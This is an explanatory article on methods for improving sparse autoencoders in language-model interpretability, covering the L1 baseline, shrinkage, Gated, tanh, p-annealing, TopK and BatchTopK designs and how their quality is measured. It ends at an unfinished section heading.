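# Methods for improving sparse autoencoders in AI interpretability

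## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is its quality measured?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by working out the computation inside it. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. Two groups published the founding results on language models in the autumn of 2023. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others,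 have since changed nearly every part of the design.

### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is one number in a layer's output. Some neurons track a recognisable concept, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make it hard to explain a model in terms of its neurons.

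The usual explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that Anthropic researchers had set out a year earlier in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the hypothesis, a model gives each concept its own direction and uses more directions than it has neurons, and the overlap does little harm because few concepts are present on any one token. For example, suppose three concepts have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values recovers the correct strengths. If two are present at strength 1, each reads only 0.5, and if all three are, they cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only when concepts are sparse, and it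 makes each neuron contribute to many directions.

Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried training models whose neurons rarely fire together, which rules superposition out, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose four equally common situations each determine a different next token, and the model has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. This persuaded the team to leave the model as it was and decompose its activations after training.

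Researchers were still disputing the superposition hypothesis in 2026, but sparse autoencoders do not strictly need it. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) points out that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if part of the model's computation took some other form.

### The baseline autoencoder

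The 2023 design has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ directions, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f + b_{dec}$$

A feature is a learned unit made up of a row of $W_{enc}$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{dec}$. The number of features is the dictionary's width. The encoder first subtracts a learned centre point, $b_{dec}$, from the input. For each feature, it then computes a weighted sum of the centred input, using the feature's row as weights, and adds a bias to get the pre-activation. ReLU (the rectified linear unit) replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which gives the feature's strength $f_i$. The decoder multiplies each $d_i$ by $f_i$, sums the results and adds $b_{dec}$ back.

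Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over a large collection of activations, while the language model itself stays frozen. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, a charge on the total strength of the active features, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavy the charge is. One would rather penalise the number of active features directly, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow.

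For example, let $x = (5, 4)$, set the biases to zero, and take a dictionary of three unit-length directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$. Suppose training has produced the encoder rows $(1, -0.75)$, $(0, 1.25)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The pre-activations are then 2, 5 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into zero, and the decoder returns $2 \cdot (1, 0) + 5 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)$, an exact reconstruction with a penalty of $7\lambda$. Using $d_1$ and $d_3$ with strengths 5 and 4 would also reconstruct $x$ exactly, but with a penalty of $9\lambda$. Both solutions use two features, but the L1 penalty favors the first because it measures the total strength of the active features rather than their number.

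The encoder rows in this example differ from the decoder directions because overlapping directions would otherwise count the same part of the input more than once. With the directions themselves as encoder rows, the pre-activations would have been 5, 6.2 and 4, all three features would have fired, and the output would have been (8.72, 8.96), which is far too large. Bricken and colleagues found that in their trained autoencoders the encoder rows of similar features tilt away from each other, which reduces this double counting. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder row and its decoder direction (1 would mean that they point the same way). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) instead used one matrix for both the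 encoder and the decoder. This halves the memory needed and makes it clear which vector represents the feature, but the paper reports some loss of performance in the model's MLP layers (the blocks of neurons between its attention layers).

Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms but chose the sparse autoencoder, partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas a sparse autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still defines the method by an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity constraint.

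### The scaling loophole

The loss as written above can be lowered by rescaling the encoder and decoder, without making the features any sparser. If we divide every encoder row and encoder bias in the toy example by ten and multiply every decoder direction by ten, the features take the values 0.2 and 0.5, and the directions become (10, 0) and (6, 8). The same two features are active and the output is still (5, 4), but the penalty drops from $7\lambda$ to $0.7\lambda$. Nothing in the loss prevents training from repeating this rescaling until the penalty is negligible.

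The 2023 papers closed this loophole by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one. Bricken and colleagues at first reset the lengths after each training step, so the optimiser's record of past gradients didn't match the actual changes to the weights. They got a small but real reduction in loss by removing the part of each gradient that would change a direction's length before taking the step.

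Another repair came from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal bulletin of work in progress. It leaves the lengths free and charges for them:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

In the rescaled example, the new penalty is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$, the same as before, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. The Anthropic team believed this was the most important change it had made to its training recipe since *Towards Monosemanticity*. After training, one can still give each direction length one by dividing it by its length and multiplying the matching encoder row and bias by that length. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) call the new term the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty because it takes the same value for any two rescalings of an autoencoder that produce identical outputs.

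### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. Fidelity, the closeness of the reconstruction to the original, has several measures. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation; 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than the mean. Delta loss is the increase in the language model's next-token prediction loss when the activation at one layer is replaced with its reconstruction before the remaining layers run. A reconstruction can have a low FVU but a high delta loss, because squared error treats every direction alike while the later layers may depend heavily on a direction in which the activations vary little.

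There is a trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. Anthropic's 2024 bulletin gives figures for autoencoders with 131,072 features on the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to) of a four-layer model. The rows differ only in $\lambda$. The third column, which Anthropic labels normalised MSE, is the same kind of measure as FVU.

| λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
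|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

The three rows are points on one sparsity-fidelity curve, with L0 on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical. None is better than the others in absolute terms, since each trades active features for accuracy at a different rate. A new training method counts as an improvement when its whole curve lies lower, meaning it leaves less error at the same L0. The comparison is fair only for the same model, layer and width. For example, Anthropic's recipe left an error of 0.066 with 38.7 active features on the MLP layer of a one-layer model, but that was because the target was easier, not because the method was better. L0 can also be unstable. In some cases, the same team found that training twice as long with half the features cut L0 by 30% while changing the squared error by less than 1%.

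Cunningham and colleagues looked for a bend in the curve, a value of L0 beyond which more active features would barely improve reconstruction, but found a smooth trade-off. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

The last column of the table needs more caution than the others. Loss recovered compares the damage that an autoencoder does with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

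$$1 - \frac{L_{recon} - L_{intact}}{L_{zero} - L_{intact}}$$

where the three quantities are the language model's loss with the reconstruction in place, with the true activation and with zeros. Everything depends on how bad zeros are. Suppose the intact loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.5, a serious deterioration. If zeroing a single MLP layer gives a loss of 3.0, the score is 50%. Zeroing the residual stream is far more destructive, because it wipes out everything the model has computed about the text up to that layer. If that gives a loss of 12.0, the score for the very same damage is 95%.

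In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-million-feature autoencoder on OpenAI's GPT-4 and reported a loss recovered of 98.2%. But with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. They reasonably prefer the second way of stating the result. The zero baseline inflates loss recovered even for MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues thought their own percentages were overestimates, and they got similarly high ones by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP.

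### Why a better curve is not the goal

Gao and colleagues argue that the sparsity-fidelity curve cannot be the final objective, using the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with a direction for every possible activation. This dictionary would have the best possible curve, because one active feature (an L0 of 1) would reconstruct any activation with zero error. But identifying that feature would only restate the activation. A milder form of this problem affects every comparison across widths. Identifying one feature out of 512 conveys 9 bits of information, while identifying one out of 131,072 conveys 17, so a wider dictionary can reach a lower error at the same L0 without its features being any more meaningful.

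Researchers want features that they can understand and that the model uses, but neither property has an agreed measure. Bricken and colleagues tried a single measure based on information content, but it did not track how interpretable the features looked, so they relied on several signals, including inspection of the features and the number of live features. The most common automatic substitute is the autointerpretability score. One language model reads passages in which a feature fires and writes an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature fires in other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the feature's actual activations.

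These scores can be high for the wrong reasons. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an explanation covering every "stop" scores well. In a control for *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic team shuffled the weights of its language model and trained an autoencoder on the result. The features got a higher median automated score than those of the real model, because so many of them each fired on a single token and were trivial to explain. A human rater still preferred the real model's features. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues described the principled evaluation of sparse autoencoders as "still in its infancy".

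### The founding results of 2023

Cunningham and colleagues built on an earlier interim report by Lee Sharkey and others, working mainly on the residual streams of two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored about 150 autoencoder features per layer against individual neurons, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The autoencoder's features scored far higher in early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M they did about as well as independent components, and in the last layer they showed hardly any gain.

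They also ran a causal test on sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. They ran the model on a version with one name changed, saved the feature values, and pasted these a few at a time into a run on the original sentence. Shifting the model's predictions to the new name took fewer and smaller edits with dictionary features than with principal components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty showed no such advantage, so sparsity seems to explain it. But the reconstructions were poor. Substituting them at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 25 to 40, which is a delta loss of about 0.47.

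Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons in far more detail. They trained on 8 billion activations and used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the feature off makes Arabic tokens less likely in the model's output. The neuron that most resembles it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a feature whose activity has a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature.

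The authors picked that example because it was easy to check, so the broader survey is stronger evidence. One of them scored the interpretability of 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, across the full range of activation strengths and without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not even guess what the neuron represented. Of the dictionary's 4,096 features, the survey left out 168 that never fired on 100 million tokens and 292 that almost never did. This dictionary recovered 79% of the loss and the widest one recovered 94.5%, both measured against zeroing the MLP, which is a generous baseline.

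The results were good enough to prompt further research, which has focused on fixing the design's faults. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of active features, and $\lambda$ controls the number of active features only indirectly. ReLU lets through every positive pre-activation, including weak, spurious ones. Many features in a wide dictionary are dead, meaning they never fire, and training a wider dictionary takes more compute. Broad features split into narrow ones, or fail to fire where a narrow feature has absorbed their direction. The loss rewards reconstructing everything in an activation, including information the model doesn't use, and two training runs may learn different dictionaries.

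## How can sparsity be enforced without shrinking the active features?

The L1 penalty is meant to switch unnecessary features off, but it also increases with the strength of the features that stay on. Training can therefore lower the loss by making every active feature a little too weak, an effect called shrinkage. In 2024, researchers tried to remove shrinkage by either changing the encoder or replacing the penalty.

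### Shrinkage in a single feature

One feature is enough to show the effect. Suppose the activation is a single number, equal to 1 whenever a concept is present, and the decoder direction has length one. If the feature takes the value $f$, the loss is

$$(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

For an activation of 1, the loss $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$ has derivative $-2(1-f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the autoencoder returns one half, even though it could reconstruct the activation perfectly. Perfect reconstruction gives a loss of 1, all from the penalty, while returning one half gives a loss of 0.75, with 0.25 from the error and 0.5 from the penalty.

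For a true value of $a$, the same calculation gives $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature, so weak features lose the largest share. With $\lambda = 1$, 5 becomes 4.5, 1 becomes 0.5, and 0.4 becomes 0. Statisticians have long known this effect from the lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty.

In a real dictionary the features overlap and nobody knows their true values, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage on the whole reconstruction. Their reconstruction bias is

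$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Dividing every reconstruction by this number gives the lowest squared error that any single rescaling can achieve. A value of 1 means no overall bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. In the one-feature example it is 0.25/0.5, or one half. Simply comparing the lengths of reconstructions and activations would be misleading, because a reconstruction that misses part of the activation tends to be shorter even without shrinkage.

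Trained autoencoders have a substantial shrinkage bias. For the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open Google model, the baseline design had a bias of 0.88 with 97 active features per token and 0.72 with 11, where a lower value means more shrinkage. A heavier penalty increases both sparsity and shrinkage.

### Why rescaling afterwards is not enough

Multiplying each feature by a correction factor after training can correct the shrinkage, but it doesn't change the learned directions, which the penalty also influences. In the previous section's toy example, the L1 penalty determined which of two equally sparse pairs of directions the autoencoder used. Removing the penalty and fine-tuning the whole autoencoder doesn't work either because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, the autoencoder would then lose its sparsity or the interpretability of its directions.

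ReLU can also shrink active features. Because directions overlap, a feature gets a noisy reading even when its concept is absent. The encoder needs a negative bias to keep these readings below zero, but this also lowers the genuine readings. Suppose that the readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the concept is absent, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A cut-off at 0 lets through half of the noise. A cut-off at 1 lets through only 16%, but ReLU returns the distance above the cut-off, so a typical genuine reading of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output restores the typical reading but spreads the others too far apart, so 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer this example as an aid to intuition and had not tested whether real features behave this way.

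### The Gated autoencoder

The Google DeepMind team's answer, published in April 2024, was the Gated autoencoder. It uses one calculation to determine whether a feature is active and another to determine how strongly:

$$g = W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}$$

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{mag}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{mag}\big)$$

Feature $i$ takes the value $m_i$ if $g_i$ is positive, and zero otherwise. In the noisy example, the gate can cut off at 1 while the magnitude path measures from 0, so a reading of 2 comes out as 2.

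Two separate encoder matrices would increase the number of parameters by half. The design avoids this by making each row of $W_{mag}$ a multiple of the matching row of $W_{gate}$, with a learned scale $e^{r_i}$ for each feature. Both paths then use the same direction for each feature but can have different scales and biases, which adds only two parameters per feature. With these shared weights, the encoder is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary one-layer encoder that replaces ReLU with JumpReLU, an activation function that has a separate threshold for each feature.

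The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(g)) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error, calculated from the gated features. The second is an L1 penalty, applied to the positive gate pre-activations because the gate's on-off output changes in a jump and provides no gradient. The jump also blocks any gradient from the first term to the gate's bias, so with only these two terms, training could lower that bias but not raise it.

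The third, auxiliary term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the activation when the positive gate pre-activations are used as feature strengths. With this term, a gate that stays shut when its concept is present increases the loss.

The L1 penalty does shrink these substitute strengths. In the one-feature example with $\lambda = 1$, the gate pre-activation settles at one half. The gate still works because its pre-activation only has to be above zero, and the magnitude path can return the correct value of 1 with a scale of 2. But if the auxiliary term could also adjust the decoder, the dictionary would partly adapt to the shrunken strengths, which would reintroduce the bias through the decoder directions. The auxiliary term therefore uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which has the same weights but passes no gradient back to them.

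The penalty still affects which features fire. In the one-feature example, the gate stays shut for a concept with a true strength below $\lambda/2$, just as a baseline feature would stay at zero. The extra pass through the decoder also increases the computation in each training step by 50%. Total training time usually increases much less, because much of it is spent running the language model or reading saved activations from disk.

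### Tests on language models

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared Gated and baseline autoencoders on GELU-1L (a one-layer model), Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the peer-reviewed version of the work. On the two larger models, they tested MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream at several depths. Because each baseline training step takes less compute, they gave the baseline 50% more features, usually 196,608 against 131,072. This makes the comparison harder for the Gated autoencoders, since a wider dictionary normally reconstructs better.

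The paper's main claim is that at many sites a Gated autoencoder needs only half as many active features as the baseline for the same fidelity. The rows below illustrate this with results for layer 20 of Gemma-7B. Each row pairs a baseline run with a Gated run that had nearly the same delta loss.

| Site | Design | L0 | Delta loss | Reconstruction bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Baseline | 27.8 | 0.4855 | 0.88 |
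| Residual stream | Gated | 12.3 | 0.4867 | 1.00 |
| MLP output | Baseline | 56.8 | 0.0186 | 0.89 |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 0.0177 | 1.00 |
| Attention output | Baseline | 32.6 | 0.0042 | 0.80 |
| Attention output | Gated | 14.8 | 0.0042 | 1.00 |

Most features were alive in all six of these runs, so the comparison is reasonably clean, but it is less so elsewhere. On the residual stream at layer 27, at most about 3% of the baseline's features ever fired, compared with roughly 30% of the Gated ones, so the gap in fidelity there must partly reflect failed baseline training. At the attention output of the same layer, replacing the true activations with reconstructions often improved Gemma's predictions, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced to a difference between their text and the text Google had trained the model on. They claim an improvement at every site in the main text of both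 versions, but list one exception in Gemma-7B in an appendix to the April version.

The Gated design mostly achieved its main purpose of avoiding shrinkage. On GELU-1L and Pythia-2.8B, its reconstructions also had a bias of about 1, while the baseline's bias fell further below 1 as the penalty grew. A few runs on Gemma-7B gave erratic values, up to 2.2 for the baseline and 2.6 for the Gated design, so the result holds only for well-behaved training runs.

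Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of the Gated autoencoder's gain over the baseline. On GELU-1L, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained baseline autoencoder and then learned a new scale and shift for the strength of each feature. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap between the baseline and a Gated autoencoder of the same width remained. They conclude that Gated training also finds better encoder and decoder directions.

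A further experiment suggests that the encoder matters more than the dictionary. The team replaced each encoder with a stronger, iterative algorithm for choosing features from the trained dictionary. The Gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best baseline dictionary did about as well as the best Gated one. That baseline dictionary came from a run with about 99 active features per token, compared with about 20 for the best Gated dictionary. A light penalty can evidently produce a good baseline dictionary, but the autoencoder's own encoder then uses too many features.

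The team also removed parts of the Gated design one at a time. Letting the auxiliary term update the decoder made the results worse, as expected from the argument for freezing it. Removing the per-feature scale made them slightly worse. Giving the two paths fully separate weights added parameters but didn't improve the results.

Part of gating's measured advantage may be achievable by simpler means. Baseline autoencoders tend to have many very weak active features, which raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that discarding these features after training might close some of the gap. They also note that the gate's jump causes trouble for integrated gradients, a method that estimates a feature's influence by adding up gradients along a path.

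### Did the features become easier to understand?

To compare the features themselves, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a double-blind rating study. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. All were authors or colleagues with experience interpreting features. They saw the features in random order and didn't know which design each came from. They marked each one as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not interpretable.

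The team scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0 and found that the Gated features averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.06, so the study could not rule out that the two designs were equally interpretable. When each language model was analysed separately, the interval included zero. The paper reasonably claims only that the Gated features are comparably interpretable. The study makes a large loss of interpretability unlikely, but it is weak evidence about faint activations, where the gate should help most, because the raters concentrated on the passages where each feature fired most strongly.

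### Anthropic's tanh penalty

One can also keep the baseline encoder and change what the penalty charges for. Ideally each active feature would cost a fixed amount, whatever its strength. Two months before the Gated paper, Anthropic reported an attempt to approximate this with the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that rises steeply from zero and then levels off:

$$\sum_i \frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f_i)$$

Near zero, the penalty rises at rate $A$, like an L1 penalty with coefficient $A$. For a strong feature, the penalty is almost constant at $A/B$, so weakening the feature barely reduces it. With $A = 1$ and $B = 4$, the feature in the one-feature example settles at 0.999 rather than 0.5.

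The sparsity-fidelity curve improved, often by a wide margin, but the features were much harder to interpret. The Anthropic team traced this to a large number of features that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. The team tried a wide range of values for $A$ and $B$ and several small changes to the architecture, but none solved the problem.

The team did not find out why. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage by penalizing strong activations, and one idea was that this also keeps features from firing too often. If the simplest form of this theory were right, a heavy enough tanh penalty should have eliminated the frequent features, but it didn't. Anthropic set the approach aside. The bulletin presents the work as preliminary, but it is a concrete example of a method that improved the curve while making the dictionary less useful.

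### p-annealing

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, approached a count gradually. Their penalty raises each feature's strength to a power $p$:

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i^{\,p_s}$$

where $s$ is the training step. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary L1 penalty, and as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches a count of active features. At $p = 0.2$, the value at which they stop, strengths of 0.1, 1 and 10 cost about 0.63, 1 and 1.58 times $\lambda$, whereas under L1 they would cost 0.1, 1 and 10 times $\lambda$. The slope never quite reaches zero, so some shrinkage remains. With $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.2$, the feature in the one-feature example settles at about 0.89.

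Starting with a low $p$ does not work well, because the loss then has many poor local minima in which training can get stuck. Karvonen and colleagues therefore train with $p = 1$ for the first 10,000 steps and then lower it steadily until the end. Changing $p$ also changes the size of the penalty, so at each step they adjust the coefficient by the ratio

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\,\frac{\sum f_i^{\,p_s}}{\sum f_i^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

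with both sums taken over recent batches. This keeps the total penalty roughly constant from one step to the next. When they instead held $\lambda$ fixed, the penalty was far too weak early in training and the results were worse than with a constant $p$. The method leaves the architecture alone, so one can also use it for the penalty on a Gated autoencoder's gates.

Anthropic had found the fault in its tanh features by inspecting them. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a test in which researchers know in advance what many of the features should be, so they used two existing small language models that predict the next move in transcripts of chess and Othello. The models receive only the transcripts, not the board, but earlier work had shown that simple classifiers can recover the positions of the pieces from the models' activations. A good autoencoder should therefore have features for facts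 such as a knight being on f3.

For each such fact, the team found the feature that best detected it and calculated its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the feature's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases in which it fires). The average of these scores is the autoencoder's coverage. A second measure, board reconstruction, uses only features with at least 95% precision on one set of 1,000 games and scores how well they recover the positions in another 1,000.

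The team trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 features. On coverage, p-annealing consistently beat a constant L1 penalty and roughly matched the Gated design, without the extra computation. In chess, however, the Gated autoencoders recovered more of the model's loss. Both methods reduced shrinkage by similar amounts. Their reconstruction bias was about 0.98 in chess but only about 0.80 in Othello, so gating evidently doesn't guarantee a bias of 1 on every model.

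Even the best autoencoders captured piece positions incompletely, with coverage of at most 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello, while classifiers trained directly on the positions scored 0.98 and 0.99. Board reconstruction was better, at 0.85 and 0.95, because many features represent a combination of pieces rather than a single one. Autoencoders trained on randomly initialised models scored only 0.01 and 0.08 on reconstruction, so the features reflect what the game models had learned. However, the researchers chose which facts to test, and a ranking based on two small game models may not carry over to natural language.

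### Use in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, Gated autoencoders and p-annealing served mainly as points of comparison in benchmarks. Most new work used TopK, which sets the number of active features directly, or JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind had adopted in July 2024 in place of Gated autoencoders. Anthropic later returned to the tanh penalty and combined it with learned thresholds. The plain L1 autoencoder is still a common baseline for new designs, and its shrinkage is still one of the first faults researchers try to correct.

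## How many features should be active at once?

With an L1 penalty, researchers have to find the $\lambda$ that gives a target L0 by trial and error, training an autoencoder with each value and measuring its L0. Gated autoencoders and p-annealing have the same drawback. In June 2024, OpenAI took the simpler approach of fixing L0 in advance. Researchers have since asked whether some choices of L0 are wrong.

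### TopK

Gao and colleagues used an activation function called TopK, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed for autoencoders in 2013:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})\big)$$

The encoder calculates the pre-activations, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder works as before. Because $k$ limits L0, no sparsity penalty is needed, and training minimises only the squared error plus a small auxiliary term, AuxK, that revives dead features. OpenAI's code also applies ReLU in case one of the $k$ largest values is negative, but this almost never happens, and the ReLU made no visible difference to training.

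Without an L1 penalty there should be no shrinkage. To check this, the OpenAI team held the decoder and the choice of active features fixed, then searched for the strengths that gave the lowest error. The best strengths were higher on average than those the encoder produced in ReLU autoencoders, but not in TopK autoencoders. Using the best strengths closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs, which agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that shrinkage explains only a small part of the Gated autoencoder's gain.

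Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, Gated and ProLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. With 32,768 features, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU or ProLU at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated. With 131,072 features, it had the lowest delta loss. They call TopK the best overall, which is fair for delta loss but overstates its reconstruction result. Matching Gated is still a good result, since a Gated training step needs 50% more computation. TopK's lead over ReLU also grew as the dictionary got wider.

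To see whether the features were easier to explain, the team described each one by the short token sequences that activate it. For a passage where a feature fires, the procedure finds the shortest stretch of preceding text that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces tokens in that stretch with padding to find out which ones matter, and treats the rest as wildcards. The team used the resulting patterns to predict where the feature would fire in new text, and scored the predictions for precision and recall. At a similar L0, recall for TopK was more than 1.5 times that for ReLU, while precision was slightly lower, at over 0.9 times that for ReLU.

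Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK features fire spuriously less often, presumably because weak pre-activations are rarely among the top $k$. But the method captures only very simple patterns, so a feature for an abstract idea would score badly under either design.

TopK autoencoders also overfit to the $k$ used in training. Raising $k$ after training reduces the error slightly at first, then makes it much worse. A feature outside the top $k$ on some token receives no gradient there, so training does not make its pre-activation on that token accurate. Gao and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a second reconstruction loss, calculated with $4k$ active features and weighted by one eighth. The autoencoder then works across a wide range of $k$, but is slightly worse at the original value.

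### Sharing the budget across a batch

A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of features, regardless of how much information the token carries. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and said they would rather fix the average number per token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) do this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the $nk$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number of features can vary between tokens.

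Take a batch of two tokens with $k = 2$, which gives a total budget of four:

| Token | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 0.5 | 1 |

If the directions are perpendicular and the pre-activations are the true strengths, TopK drops the 3 and the 0.2, for a total squared error of $9 + 0.04 = 9.04$. BatchTopK drops the 0.5 and the 0.2, for an error of $0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$, with the same average L0.

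*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which can be thought of here as how much an extra active feature must reduce the error to be included. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, so it can leave out a third feature on A that would reduce the error by 9 while keeping a second feature on B that reduces it by only 0.25. BatchTopK has one multiplier for the whole batch.

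The drawback is that a token's features depend on the other tokens in its batch. If A shared a batch with a token whose pre-activations were 9, 8, 7 and 6, A would get no features at all. This would be unacceptable when someone uses the autoencoder to study a particular sentence, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\min\{f_{ij} : f_{ij} > 0\}\big]$$

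The threshold $\theta$ is the smallest surviving value in a batch, averaged over multiple batches. At inference, a feature is active if its pre-activation exceeds $\theta$. If $\theta$ were 0.8, A would have three active features and B one, whatever other text the autoencoder was processing. The result is a JumpReLU encoder in which all features share one threshold.

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens for each model and setting $k$ to 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK generally had lower error and lower delta loss than TopK on both models. It also had lower error and delta loss than JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma, it had lower error than JumpReLU at every $k$ but lower delta loss only at $k = 16$. BatchTopK is also more practical than JumpReLU because one can specify L0 instead of searching for a penalty that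 produces it.

The trained autoencoders used a single feature for some tokens and more than 80 for others. Many of the tokens with very few active features were the marker that opens each text, which is always the same and so needs little description. The paper didn't test whether the features were interpretable, but its authors expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK features because the designs are so similar. BatchTopK is still common. For example, every autoencoder in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it, with a threshold estimated from training.

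### Other ways to divide the budget

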